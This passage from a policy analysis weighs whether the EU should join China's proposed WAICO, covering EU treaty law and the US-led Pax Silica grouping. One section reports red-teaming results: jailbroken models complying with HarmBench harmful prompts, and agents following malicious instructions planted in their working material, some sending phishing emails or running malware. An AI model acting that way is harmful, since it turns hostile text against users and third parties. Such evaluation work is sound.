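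China has little reason to fill this gap, because it is the only signatory whose companies build models near the frontier. Any limit WAICO placed on those models would apply to Chinese companies but not to their American rivals. China and the United States agreed to hold a separate dialogue on AI after President Trump visited Beijing in May, according to Ng and Chan. That dialogue is a more natural place to discuss limits because both sides have something to give up.

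WAICO could more easily help its members test the models they import. The Council can set up working groups, and one of these could translate safety tests into local languages or collect reports of failures. A similar Chinese initiative already exists outside WAICO. Tanner and colleagues report that in July, at an ITU summit in Geneva, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organizations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating AI models.

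China also has a body that presents itself as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of universities and research institutes whose main job was to represent China abroad. The association did not test models itself, but three of its members did: the academy behind the Geneva initiative, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their tests ranged from outputs that might harm China's image to whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals, and Singer and colleagues found the quality sometimes hard to judge. This may have changed since. In commentary for DigiChina after Xi's speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy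 Trivium China predicted more testing before release, though Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group still described China's requirements for the underlying models as modest.

Foreign testers have found weak safeguards in some Chinese models. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested several models on 50 requests chosen at random from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts. They used an automated method to "jailbreak" the models, which means wording the requests so that the models would not refuse. DeepSeek's R1 did worst, complying with all 50. Some American models did almost as badly, with Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 complying with 96% and OpenAI's GPT-4o with 86%, while OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26%.

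The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a much wider gap in September 2025, when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also planted malicious instructions in the material that AI agents were working on. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on the American models, and in the simulation some sent phishing emails or ran malware. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which wants the world to buy American AI, so independent replication would be useful. Both evaluations covered DeepSeek models that are now old, so they are poor evidence about Kimi K3 or other recent Chinese systems.

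The results matter for WAICO because its members would run such models themselves. A company that runs its own model can add filters and cut off abusers, but a ministry that downloads the weights has to do this itself, and anyone with a copy can train the safeguards away. Teaching officials to test and monitor a model would be a sensible use of some of the 5,000 training places, but China has not published a curriculum.

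### What China wants from it

Chinese officials describe WAICO as a public good, and Sun counted it among the "international public goods" that China provides. Economists use the term for something that nobody can be shut out of and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Published open-weight models come close to this. The training places do not, since there are only 5,000 and China presumably decides who gets one. Nor does the matching platform, which is for members. WAICO itself is more like a club that any state can apply to join, though membership could still be worth a lot to a country that few others are offering to help.

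WAICO could help other countries while also serving China's interests. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that the spread of China's approach to governance makes it easier for Chinese companies to export their models and harder for American ones to compete. The consultant George Chen told Ng and Chan that he sees WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica. But Li proposed WAICO about five months before the United States launched Pax Silica, so the rivalry may have sped up the work but can't have inspired the idea.

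In the CEIAS collection, Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that China wants open-weight models to become the world's default, because cost and access matter more to most countries than small gains in performance. But she thinks Chinese companies may lack the money to keep competing, because nobody can charge much for models whose weights anyone can use, and fierce competition at home squeezes margins further.

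The first half of this is well supported. Stanciuc reports that Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama across 2026. Downloads are a loose measure, since one developer's automated system can fetch the same model thousands of times, but the gap is very large. However, this happened without WAICO, and countries can download Qwen without joining anything. If García Herrero is right about profits, the supply of free models is also less secure than Xi's praise for open source suggests. Schaefer noted speculation that rising training costs and safety worries would push Chinese companies to close their models, and Arcesati mentioned media reports of possible government restrictions on foreign access.

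Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, calls WAICO "an institutionalized container" for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and thinks it is a mistake to see it mainly as a norm-setting body. In her view, it helps China gain more partners, build a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN, and open channels for Chinese AI. She expects norms to spread more through the technology than through documents.

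The record so far best fits the idea of WAICO as a container for other initiatives. The BRICS centre and the weather system both existed before the treaty, and Xi made his promises without giving WAICO a role in them. But WAICO would not need a voting Council and a scale of dues if it were only a container, so China seems to want at least the option of something more. WAICO has not yet widened China's circle of partners much. All ten members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization except India appear on SESEC's list, and most of the large signatories already work with China in that organization or in BRICS.

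Approaching the EU would fit this part of her reading better than the official account. The EU does not need training places or a weather-warning system from China, and its companies can already download Chinese models. But as a member or even an observer, it would give WAICO a large partner from outside China's usual circle.

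## How the EU would decide whether to join

To become a full member of WAICO, the EU would need a recommendation from the Commission, three decisions by the Council and, almost certainly, the consent of the European Parliament. This procedure took three years and nine months the last time the EU used it for a treaty on AI. Before the EU could join, WAICO's signatories would also have to amend their treaty, which admits only states. A national government could join much faster by itself, within limits set by the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission could also settle for something less than membership.

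### From recommendation to ratification

Article 218 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) governs how the EU enters agreements with other countries and international organizations. The table shows the steps and when the EU took each one for the Framework Convention on AI, a human rights treaty from the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe is a 46-country organization separate from the EU and its Council. The dates come from the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026), *Council Decision (EU) 2024/2218* (2024), *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), and the Council of Europe (2026).

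| Step | Who acts | Vote needed | Date for the AI convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation to open talks | Commission | Majority of commissioners | 18 August 2022 |
| Mandate to negotiate | Council | Qualified majority | 21 November 2022 |
| Negotiation | Commission | None | Ended 17 May 2024 |
| Decision to sign | Council | Qualified majority | 28 August 2024 |
| Consent | European Parliament | Majority of votes cast | 11 March 2026 |
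| Decision to conclude | Council | Qualified majority | 21 April 2026 |
| Ratification | EU | None | 15 May 2026 |

The Commission can block the process by not making a recommendation. Ministers can ask for one, but the Commission may decline if it gives its reasons. If an agreement concerned only foreign and security policy, the EU's foreign policy chief would make the recommendation instead, every government would normally have a veto, and Parliament would have no vote. This route is unlikely because WAICO deals with civilian AI.

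Under Article 16 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, a qualified majority normally requires at least 55% of the member states, or 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Thirteen governments can therefore block a decision, as can four whose countries have more than 35% of the population. Germany and France together have about a third of the population, so they would need only two medium-sized allies to block a decision. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

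Opening the talks may be harder than approving the result. *Article 238* (2008), on the EU's legal site EUR-Lex, raises the threshold to 72% of the member states, or 20 countries, when the Council does not act on a Commission "proposal". Article 218 uses that word for the decisions to sign and conclude an agreement, but uses "recommendation" for the negotiating mandate. A literal reading would therefore allow eight governments to block the opening of talks.

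When it grants the mandate, the Council can give the Commission instructions and appoint a committee of national officials for it to consult. Once the talks end, the Council decides whether the EU signs, and the Commission arranges the signature. The two institutions disputed who should arrange signatures until April 2024, when the Court of Justice ruled for the Commission in a case about a fisheries agreement with Gabon (C-551/21).

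Parliament must consent to agreements that set up an institutional framework for cooperation, have important budgetary implications, or cover fields where it legislates together with the Council. WAICO has a governing body, and part of its work overlaps with the AI Act, so Parliament would almost certainly have a vote. It can accept or reject an agreement but not amend it.

Parliament's approval is probably the hardest step for any agreement with China. In May 2021, its members voted 599 to 30 to freeze their work on an investment agreement that the Commission had negotiated with Beijing, because China had imposed sanctions on several of them. Parliament's critical report of October 2026, which China's mission protested against, suggests that a majority for joining an organization in Shanghai may not be easy to win.

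Any member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court of Justice whether a planned agreement is compatible with the EU treaties. If the Court finds that it is not, the EU cannot join unless the parties change the agreement or the member states revise the EU treaties. The request must come before the EU is bound by the agreement, but it can come before negotiations begin. The Court accepted such a request in the 1990s, about joining the European Convention on Human Rights (Opinion 2/94). It ruled only on whether the EU had the power to join, because it did not know the terms. WAICO's treaty already has a text, so the Court would have more information.

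The same procedure can settle who has the power to conclude an agreement. The Commission used it for a trade agreement with Singapore (Advocate General's opinion, Court of Justice, 2016) and waited 22 months for the final answer. A single government therefore cannot veto joining WAICO, but it could probably cause a long delay.

### Whether the EU could join alone

The EU can act only where its member states have given it the power, which lawyers call competence. Under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU alone can conclude an international agreement in three situations: when an EU law provides for the agreement, when the EU needs it to use its internal powers, or when the agreement "may affect common rules or alter their scope". The third situation comes from the 1971 AETR judgment, which concerned an agreement on lorry drivers' working hours. It is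 meant to prevent a country from making commitments to outsiders that interfere with rules it has agreed with its EU partners.

The Framework Convention met this test. In its 2026 decision, the Council of the European Union found that the convention and the AI Act "coincide to a large extent". The AI Act mostly sets one standard for the whole EU, so the Council concluded that only the EU should become a party.

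The case for exclusive power is weaker with WAICO because of the work it would do. Its work on technical standards is closest to the AI Act, which sets requirements for AI systems and relies on European standards to explain how companies can meet them. If WAICO's members agreed on a different way to test the same systems, EU countries that belonged to it could face conflicting commitments.

In 2014 the Court ruled that the Council could fix the position member states took on some recommendations of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine, although the EU is not a member (C-399/12). The recommendations bind nobody, but these ones had legal effects because EU law referred to them directly. WAICO has no standards yet for EU law to refer to, and any it issued would have no legal effect in Europe unless the EU chose to adopt them. So for now, WAICO's mandate to "align and coordinate" standards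 is a fairly weak ground for claiming that the whole treaty affects EU rules.

The EU would have a strong claim to speak on standards but no exclusive claim over WAICO's main priority, training for developing countries. In development aid and research, the EU and its member states run their own programmes side by side, and EU action does not stop a national government from acting too, for example by training officials in Laos.

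Some governments would resist even a limited claim. Portugal disputed the EU's exclusive power over the Framework Convention in a statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024). It argued that the convention touched on matters that the AI Act leaves out, especially national security. The ministers did not accept this, but they added a paragraph requiring a fresh assessment of competence for every future AI agreement, so Commission lawyers could not simply reuse their reasoning about the convention for WAICO.

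If the power is shared, the EU and its member states can join together through a mixed agreement. The EU can also act alone on shared matters if the Council has the votes for it, as the Court confirmed in a 2017 case about an international rail organization (C-600/14). Member states must take part when an agreement includes something outside the EU's powers, but WAICO's known functions do not seem to include anything outside them.

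Governments often insist on a mixed agreement anyway, because it gives them a direct role. The law professor Robert Schütze counts mixed agreements and the duty of loyal cooperation among the constitutional safeguards for shared powers. Mixed agreements take longer, since each country has to ratify them under its own rules. The EU's trade agreement with Canada, signed in 2016, still needed approval from several national parliaments years later.

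### What a single government could do

EU law allows a member state to join an international organization but limits what the state may do as a member, even if the EU itself can't join.

In 2005 Greece submitted a proposal to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, on how to check whether ships and ports were following international security rules. The EU had written those rules into its own law the year before. Greece was an IMO member, the EU was not, and the proposal was not binding. The Court of Justice still ruled in 2009 (C-45/07) that Greece had breached EU law, because the proposal could start a process that led to new rules. Greece complained that the Commission had refused to put its idea before the relevant EU committee, but the Court held that this did not entitle Greece to act alone. Cremona (2009) notes in *Extending the Reach of the AETR Principle*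 that the ruling extended the 1971 doctrine to an act that only begins such a process, and to rules that would not have bound the EU directly.

Sweden's case (C-246/07) concerned a field in which the EU and its member states share power. In July 2005, Sweden proposed adding PFOS, a chemical used in stain-proof fabrics and firefighting foam, to the list of substances to be eliminated under the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants. The EU and its member states had discussed which chemicals to propose but had not agreed on PFOS, according to a summary of *Case C-246/07 Commission v. Sweden (PFOS)*. The Court of Justice ruled against Sweden in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2010). It found that the governments had a common strategy of not proposing PFOS at that time, although they had never formally adopted one, and that Sweden had broken its duty of loyalty by departing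 from it.

The judgment protects the EU's bargaining position, because a member state that acts alone weakens the EU and its members in negotiations with the convention's other parties (van Zeben 2017). Delgado Casteleiro and Larik are more critical, arguing in *The Duty to Remain Silent* that the Court has turned a duty to cooperate into a duty for member states to refrain from acting. They have a point, since Sweden wanted stricter control of a dangerous chemical and the Court told it, in effect, to wait for the others.

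A government that joined WAICO for its training programmes would run little legal risk. But if, without an agreed EU position, it then proposed or backed a standard for testing AI systems that the AI Act covers, the Commission could rely on the judgment against Greece. The two activities may be hard to separate in practice, because the same WAICO meeting could cover both training courses and testing methods.

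A Council mandate would tighten the limits on member states. In 2005, in cases against Luxembourg and Germany about inland shipping, the Court held that once the Council authorizes the Commission to negotiate, member states must at least cooperate closely with the Commission and may even have to refrain from acting on their own. No such mandate for WAICO is known, and the briefing that national experts reportedly received in October is not a common strategy. But if those discussions led governments to agree to hold off on signing, a government that signed anyway would be in a position much like Sweden's.

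Enforcement is slow. The Commission has to take the government to court, and it usually has to bring a second case to get fines if the government ignores the first judgment. Nearly five years passed between Sweden's proposal and the ruling. By then, the Stockholm Convention's parties had already restricted PFOS.

### How Europe has joined other organizations

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which changed its rules to admit the EU, shows how the EU and its member states can belong to the same organization. The EU declared which of the FAO's subjects fall within EU powers. Before each meeting, the EU and its member states announce who will vote on each item, and if the EU votes, the member states do not. The EU leaves voting in elections and on the budget to its member states, and pays towards administrative costs instead of ordinary dues.

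Dividing the votes this way would suit WAICO's mix of subjects quite well, with the EU voting on standards and the member states on training. It would probably also lead to disputes over who should vote. In the 1990s, the Council let the member states vote on an FAO agreement about fishing vessels, and the Commission sued. The Court agreed with the Commission that the EU should have cast the vote (C-25/94). The arrangement would also require some EU countries to be members of WAICO, and none are.

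The EU could join the Framework Convention without an amendment because it took part in drafting the text. Article 30, in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), opens the convention for signature by the EU by name. Those that join later have to use Article 31, which mentions only states. If the Commission ever wants the EU to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, it has missed the easiest time to ask for membership, which was during drafting.

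The Council of the European Union voted to sign the convention in August 2024, with 24 governments in favour and three abstaining. A union that joins alone could have one vote where its members would have had 27, so the Council decided that the EU should ask for 27 votes in the convention's governing conference. The Council also decided that if the EU does not get them, the Commission should propose letting the member states join as well. In statements recorded with the vote, France warned that it would consider "all appropriate steps" if neither happened, while the Commission promised only to consider other courses of action and reserved its right to decide what to propose. WAICO could raise the same problem on a smaller scale, since the EU might have a single vote alongside those of Laos and Lesotho.

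Parliament approved the Council of Europe's AI convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial meeting in Moldova. In late October the EU was still the only one of 21 signatories to have ratified, according to the Dutch government treaty database Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention takes effect at least three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) listed no changes to it in November. Even if several countries had ratified in the last days of October, the convention could not take effect before February 2027.

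The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) is the closest precedent for joining a Chinese-led body against American wishes. Britain, then in the EU, announced on 12 March 2015 that it would apply. An American official complained to the Financial Times of Britain's "constant accommodation" of China. Germany, France and Italy followed Britain within a week, and 14 of the bank's 57 founding members were EU countries, including Britain.

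The EU countries in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank joined individually because the bank admits members of the World Bank or the Asian Development Bank, and the EU belongs to neither. Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which gives the EU sole power to conclude international agreements that may affect its common rules, was hardly an issue, since buying shares in a development bank does not change those rules. Countries that applied by the end of March 2015 helped negotiate the bank's founding agreement. Those in the euro area now share a seat on its board, so joining separately did not stop them from coordinating later.

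But the AIIB is a weak guide to what governments would do about WAICO. The bank gave its shareholders a vote on how its money was used and their companies a chance to win construction contracts, while WAICO has no known budget and its text is already fixed. The United States also did little more than complain in 2015, whereas in 2026 it was preparing to make countries choose sides. The bank does show that one large country's decision can quickly change what its neighbours consider acceptable. If that happened again, the Commission might end up coordinating European countries that had already joined, instead of leading them into WAICO.

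### Observer status and other partial forms

Observer status would avoid most of these problems, since it would probably need no amendment. Observers' rights vary a lot between organizations. At the UN General Assembly, the EU has been able to speak and present proposals since 2011, but it cannot vote.

Article 220 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to "maintain such relations as are appropriate" with international organizations outside a short list that includes the UN and the Council of Europe. The Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief handle those relations and could use this article to set up a modest working arrangement, in which the two secretariats exchange documents and invite each other's experts to workshops. If observer status came with legal duties, such as a fee, the EU would probably need a formal agreement under Article 218.

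The EU could also act through its member states, if some of them joined. It does this at the International Maritime Organization, where only states are members. The Commission objected when the Council chose the country holding its rotating presidency to submit a joint paper there on ship fuels, but the Court of Justice rejected the complaint in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022).

A non-binding memorandum of understanding creates no legal obligations and so does not trigger Article 218, which may make it look like the easiest option. In 2013, the Commission signed a non-binding addendum to an existing memorandum with Switzerland, extending Swiss financial contributions for newer EU members to Croatia, which had just joined. The Council had agreed to the talks but not to the final text, so it sued the Commission.

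In 2016 the Court annulled the Commission's decision to sign (C-660/13). The judges reasoned that signing even a non-binding text with another country means making policy for the EU, which is the Council's job. The Council's approval of the talks did not authorize the Commission to sign, because governments could not yet know what the Commission would negotiate.

The same reasoning would very likely apply to a memorandum with WAICO, or with the Chinese government about it. The Court did not prescribe a voting rule, but the Council's default is a qualified majority, so a single unwilling government probably couldn't block the memorandum. Parliament would have no right of consent. The Commission could still send officials to a workshop in Shanghai without asking the Council, as long as nobody signed anything there.

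## The American-led grouping the EU has already joined

The EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026 by signing a declaration that is not legally binding and does not bar signatories from joining other organizations. But in August Reuters reported on a draft US letter that would make countries choose between Pax Silica and the Chinese alternative. Kazakhstan has signed up to both, apparently without any penalty so far.

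### What the signatories agreed to

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration when the United States launched the grouping in December 2025, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. They were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The EU attended the launch as a guest, along with Canada, Taiwan and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

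NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the declaration. The signatories "encourage efforts to partner" on a long list of things AI needs, from energy and mineral refining to semiconductors, data networks and the models themselves. They set no quantities, deadlines or budgets. On chips and minerals, they mainly aim to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could cut off deliveries to apply political pressure.

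The declaration never names China, but several passages are clearly about it. The signatories want to protect investment from "state-backed overcapacity" and dumping. They also want to coordinate efforts to keep sensitive technologies away from "countries or entities of concern", and to ensure that such countries do not control the data centres and networks they build. The declaration does not use the term "export controls", though NE Global expected coordinated export controls and investment screening to follow.

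In return, the signatories "will endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of AI technology. For the EU, that mostly means American chips and models. The signatories promise only to try, and a government that was refused chips could not enforce the promise.

At the launch, the State Department said Pax Silica was "not about isolating others", according to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, was blunter when he welcomed the EU in June, saying it meant "Less dependence on adversaries", according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026).

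| When | Who signed the declaration | Total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| January to May 2026 | Finland, India, Norway, Philippines, Qatar, Sweden, United Arab Emirates | 14 |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama | 24 |
| July 2026 | Italy | 25 |

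ITIF also counted 25 signatories in August, the latest total from a named source. Some lists also include Paraguay and Portugal, which would make 27, but Tanner and colleagues don't name either among the ten that joined in June. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

Critics have called Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and have noted that Canada and Mexico are missing. Bean reports these criticisms in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but is still optimistic about the grouping's prospects.

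### How the EU signed

The declaration is not a treaty, so the EU did not need the long procedure it would use to join WAICO, and the European Parliament had no vote. The Commission still asked the Council first, as the Court of Justice had required in the case about the Swiss memorandum.

By then Sweden and Finland had signed individually, in March and April. This put pressure on the EU to join as a bloc, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour. France and several others had doubts about how the grouping would be run, how it related to the G7, and whether it would limit the EU's freedom to set its own export controls and screen foreign investments. Some governments also feared that the United States would use it to divide the member states, as Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise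 Commission* reported.

The Commission's answers satisfied them. The member states' ambassadors approved the signature on 3 June without discussion, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026), and the Council was due to confirm their approval on 8 June.

A senior Commission official travelled to the United States on Tuesday 23 June to sign Pax Silica, spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026). EconoTimes dates the signature to 25 June, but that was probably the day the Commission announced it. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, had already told the Financial Times by 24 June that the EU had joined.

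The Commission signed for the whole EU, as Rapporteur said. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes the signature as made "on behalf of the EU". But the EU takes part only in areas where its member states have given it powers, so member states can still sign for themselves. Six have done so: Sweden, Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Italy. The other 21 are covered only by the EU's signature, except Portugal if the longer lists are correct.

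The EU promised very little. In its public announcement, the Commission committed to working with partners on AI and supply chain security. In a statement to the Council, seen by Agence Europe, the Commission mostly listed what the declaration would not affect: the EU's regulatory autonomy, its export controls, its screening of foreign investments and the division of powers with member states. It also promised to keep the Council informed and to seek its guidance before meetings.

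The statement also said the Commission was joining on the understanding that an August 2025 joint statement with the United States guaranteed the EU's access to advanced semiconductors. The Commission planned to ask Washington to confirm that there would be no export restrictions. It is unclear whether Washington did so. The EU had said in the trade deal that it would buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

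France objected to Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited by Tao (2026) in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* made a similar point about timing, since Brussels had just presented a plan to depend less on foreign technology, including American technology. The Commission believes international cooperation helps reduce this dependence. That is easier to believe for minerals, where Pax Silica could help Europe find suppliers outside China, than for AI chips, where it could tie Europe more closely to American companies.

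Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) objected to the procedure because the European Parliament held no debate before the ambassadors gave their approval and the Commission published no impact assessment. The article overstates the case by writing that the EU "bound itself". Its complaint about scrutiny is reasonable, though, because a political commitment can be hard to abandon even without legal force, especially if the other side starts to treat it as exclusive.

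### The draft letter

The letter concerns a second American text, the AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 countries including the United States signed at the Pax Silica summit in June. The State Department published the list of signatories on 26 June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation, private investment in data centres, and work on both open and closed models. They also plan to explore jointly exporting their "AI stack", meaning chips, networks, models and the software that runs on them.

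Reuters reported the draft letter on 14 August, citing a US official and an internal document. The State Department had addressed the draft to the statement's 35 signatories, which include the United States. The American officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". They called signing the Pax Silica declaration "a commitment" that a country could not combine with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Countries that joined both would be excluded from the American group.

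The draft named neither China nor WAICO, but the official who spoke to Reuters said "you can't have it both ways" and described the rival as an initiative that China had designed to advance a competing vision for AI.

There is no public evidence that the State Department sent the letter. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when it would be sent or whether officials would change it first. The department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". Stanciuc reported later in August that the letter was still unsent. In mid-September, *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026) ("Singapore considers joining China-led AI organization; experts fear US technology sanctions"), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, still described it as something Washington was preparing. American diplomats may have delivered the same message in private, or the leak may have conveyed it well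 enough.

It is also unclear whether the EU would receive one. Italy signed the AI Opportunity Statement, but the signatories are usually described as countries or nations, and the EU is neither. Even so, the draft's main argument is about what signing the Pax Silica declaration means, and the EU has signed it.

The draft's wording leaves the EU some room. It rules out only "membership", and only in initiatives whose expectations conflict with American ones. The EU would probably be just an observer at WAICO, and the Commission could argue that a training programme for developing countries creates no such conflict. But the American official objected more broadly to "signing up", and Washington would decide for itself what counted as a conflict.

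China's embassy in Washington said it opposed politicizing trade and technology. In *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), Chinese observers said the American approach was doomed to fail. The China analyst Rui Ma thought the letter might do the United States more harm than good, according to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (2026). Ma argued that other countries see the United States using supply chains as a weapon while China offers open technology, and that they change alliances when their incentives change. This contrast is a little too simple, since Beijing was itself considering limits on foreign access to its best models.

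### Whether a country can belong to both

Nothing in the published texts prevents a government from belonging to both groups. WAICO's treaty will bind its members once it is in force, but the known obligations are modest: paying dues, cooperating on AI risks and taking part in the organization's work. Pax Silica's signatories make larger political commitments, but none are legally binding. A country could join WAICO and still refuse to buy Chinese equipment for its data centres.

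The details would cause friction. WAICO aims to promote joint research and match members with suppliers, while Pax Silica's signatories want to keep sensitive technology away from countries of concern. This conflict would be manageable, because a European company that found a Chinese customer through WAICO would still need an export licence for anything on the EU's control list. Exports of AI systems could cause more trouble. The AI Opportunity Statement's signatories hope to sell their technology to many of the countries that WAICO's platform would serve, so a government in both groups would be promoting rival products.

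According to CCTV's July report, WAICO's members can keep cooperating with third parties. This assurance is probably sincere, because China wants as many signatories as it can get and gains little by demanding loyalty. China also gives up nothing by offering it, since the threat of exclusion comes from Washington.

Kazakhstan is the only country confirmed to have signed both the Pax Silica and WAICO agreements. Its government said that it joined Pax Silica on 25 June, and American officials celebrated it as the first Central Asian country in the group and a source of critical minerals. Three weeks later it signed WAICO's agreement, which caused alarm in Washington, according to Reuters. The Kazakh embassy did not respond to questions.

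There are no reports that the United States has expelled or punished Kazakhstan, and EconoTimes still described it as belonging to both groups at the end of October. This is encouraging for a government that wants to join both, but it is weak evidence that another country would be treated the same way. Kazakhstan has minerals that the United States wants, and Washington may never have sent its warning. Kazakhstan is also not known to have ratified the WAICO treaty, and American officials may be waiting to see whether it does.

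Singapore could be a better guide for Europe, since it is a rich country and a founder of Pax Silica. China has invited it to join WAICO. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told parliament in September that the government would consider the invitation alongside its other partnerships, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). Teo cares about making AI systems work across borders, because conflicting standards would burden Singaporean companies. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told reporters that membership could give the country more say over AI standards if WAICO proved effective and independent. 蕃新聞 reported that other analysts warned of American technology sanctions. It is unclear whether Singapore has since joined.

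Mario Nobile, who runs the Italian government's digital agency, caused a row at home by attending the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. He told Chinese state television that he shared Xi Jinping's view that AI should serve the common good. Decode39's *AI, does Italy stand with China?* (2026) called this a "strategic contradiction", because an Italian envoy had just signed the American statement. Decode39's sister publication urged the government to distance itself from the trip and consider whether Nobile should keep his job. Italy still joined Pax Silica at the end of July, so Washington evidently did not object to the visit enough to keep Italy out. If Commission officials attended a WAICO workshop, the political consequences would probably also be limited to some bad press.

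### What Washington could withhold

The only penalty threatened in the draft letter is exclusion from Pax Silica, and so far the EU would lose little by it. Members get access to shared investment opportunities, but the known projects are small or far away. At the June summit, Helberg announced one called Pax Pass, which would move AI goods through Panama faster by checking and approving shipments in advance (The National, 2026). The State Department has offered three grants of between $1 million and $50 million for a system of this kind, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. Missing out on faster clearance there would affect few European companies. The group could become more valuable if it leads to large mining or chip projects.

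Chips are a much more serious matter because European AI developers depend heavily on American designs. Mistral, the French company and Europe's best-known model developer, used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors to train the preview of its latest large model, according to EconoTimes. The EU's planned AI gigafactories will need far more. The United States has the legal means to restrict such sales. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to 17 of the 27 EU countries. The Trump administration scrapped it that May, before companies had to comply. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that Pax Silica offers partners access to the technology and does not "yet" attach a licensing requirement.

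There is little evidence that Washington would cut off chips to the EU because of WAICO. No official is known to have threatened it, and the United States would lose much of the $40 billion in sales it negotiated. The EU could also retaliate, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Still, the Commission thought the risk real enough to ask for a guarantee in June, when its relations with Washington on this subject were good. If Washington did apply pressure, it would be more likely to slow licences than to impose a ban, and it could deny that the delays were connected with China.

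Access to models may be easier to interrupt, because a company can switch off a service in hours. The US government showed in June that it was willing to interrupt access when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models for some weeks, though its reasons had nothing to do with WAICO. Experts cited in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) said such improvised decisions were hurting American efforts to sell AI abroad. Restricting access to punish the EU would make that problem worse and give European customers a good reason to download Chinese models.

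The EU can't count on the restraint that the United States showed in 2015 over the Chinese-led infrastructure bank, because the current administration is more willing to use economic pressure. The mildest response would be a private protest. The United States could plausibly exclude the EU from Pax Silica if the EU became a full member of WAICO, but a protest seems more likely if the EU became only an observer.

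Because six member states signed separately, Washington could exclude the EU and still work with Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the others. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, argues that American strategy already treats a fragmented Europe as easier to manage, and that the lack of a common chip policy weakens Europe's bargaining position. The Netherlands matters most here because it controls the export licences for ASML's machines and would keep its own seat.

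## What the EU would gain and give up

Joining WAICO would bring the EU little it cannot get elsewhere. EU officials already discuss AI with China, European and Chinese standards bodies already meet, and anyone can download Chinese open-weight models. WAICO could add regular contact with a few dozen developing countries that are still choosing their AI systems and rules. In return, the EU would publicly associate itself with an organization that China promotes alongside its idea of digital sovereignty, and whose members include several governments the EU has sanctioned.

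### China's principles and the AI Act

European officials could agree with much of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It calls for AI that always remains under human control, tests based on the level of risk, protection of personal data, and safeguards against bias by ethnicity, belief or gender. The AI Act has similar aims and also sorts systems by risk.

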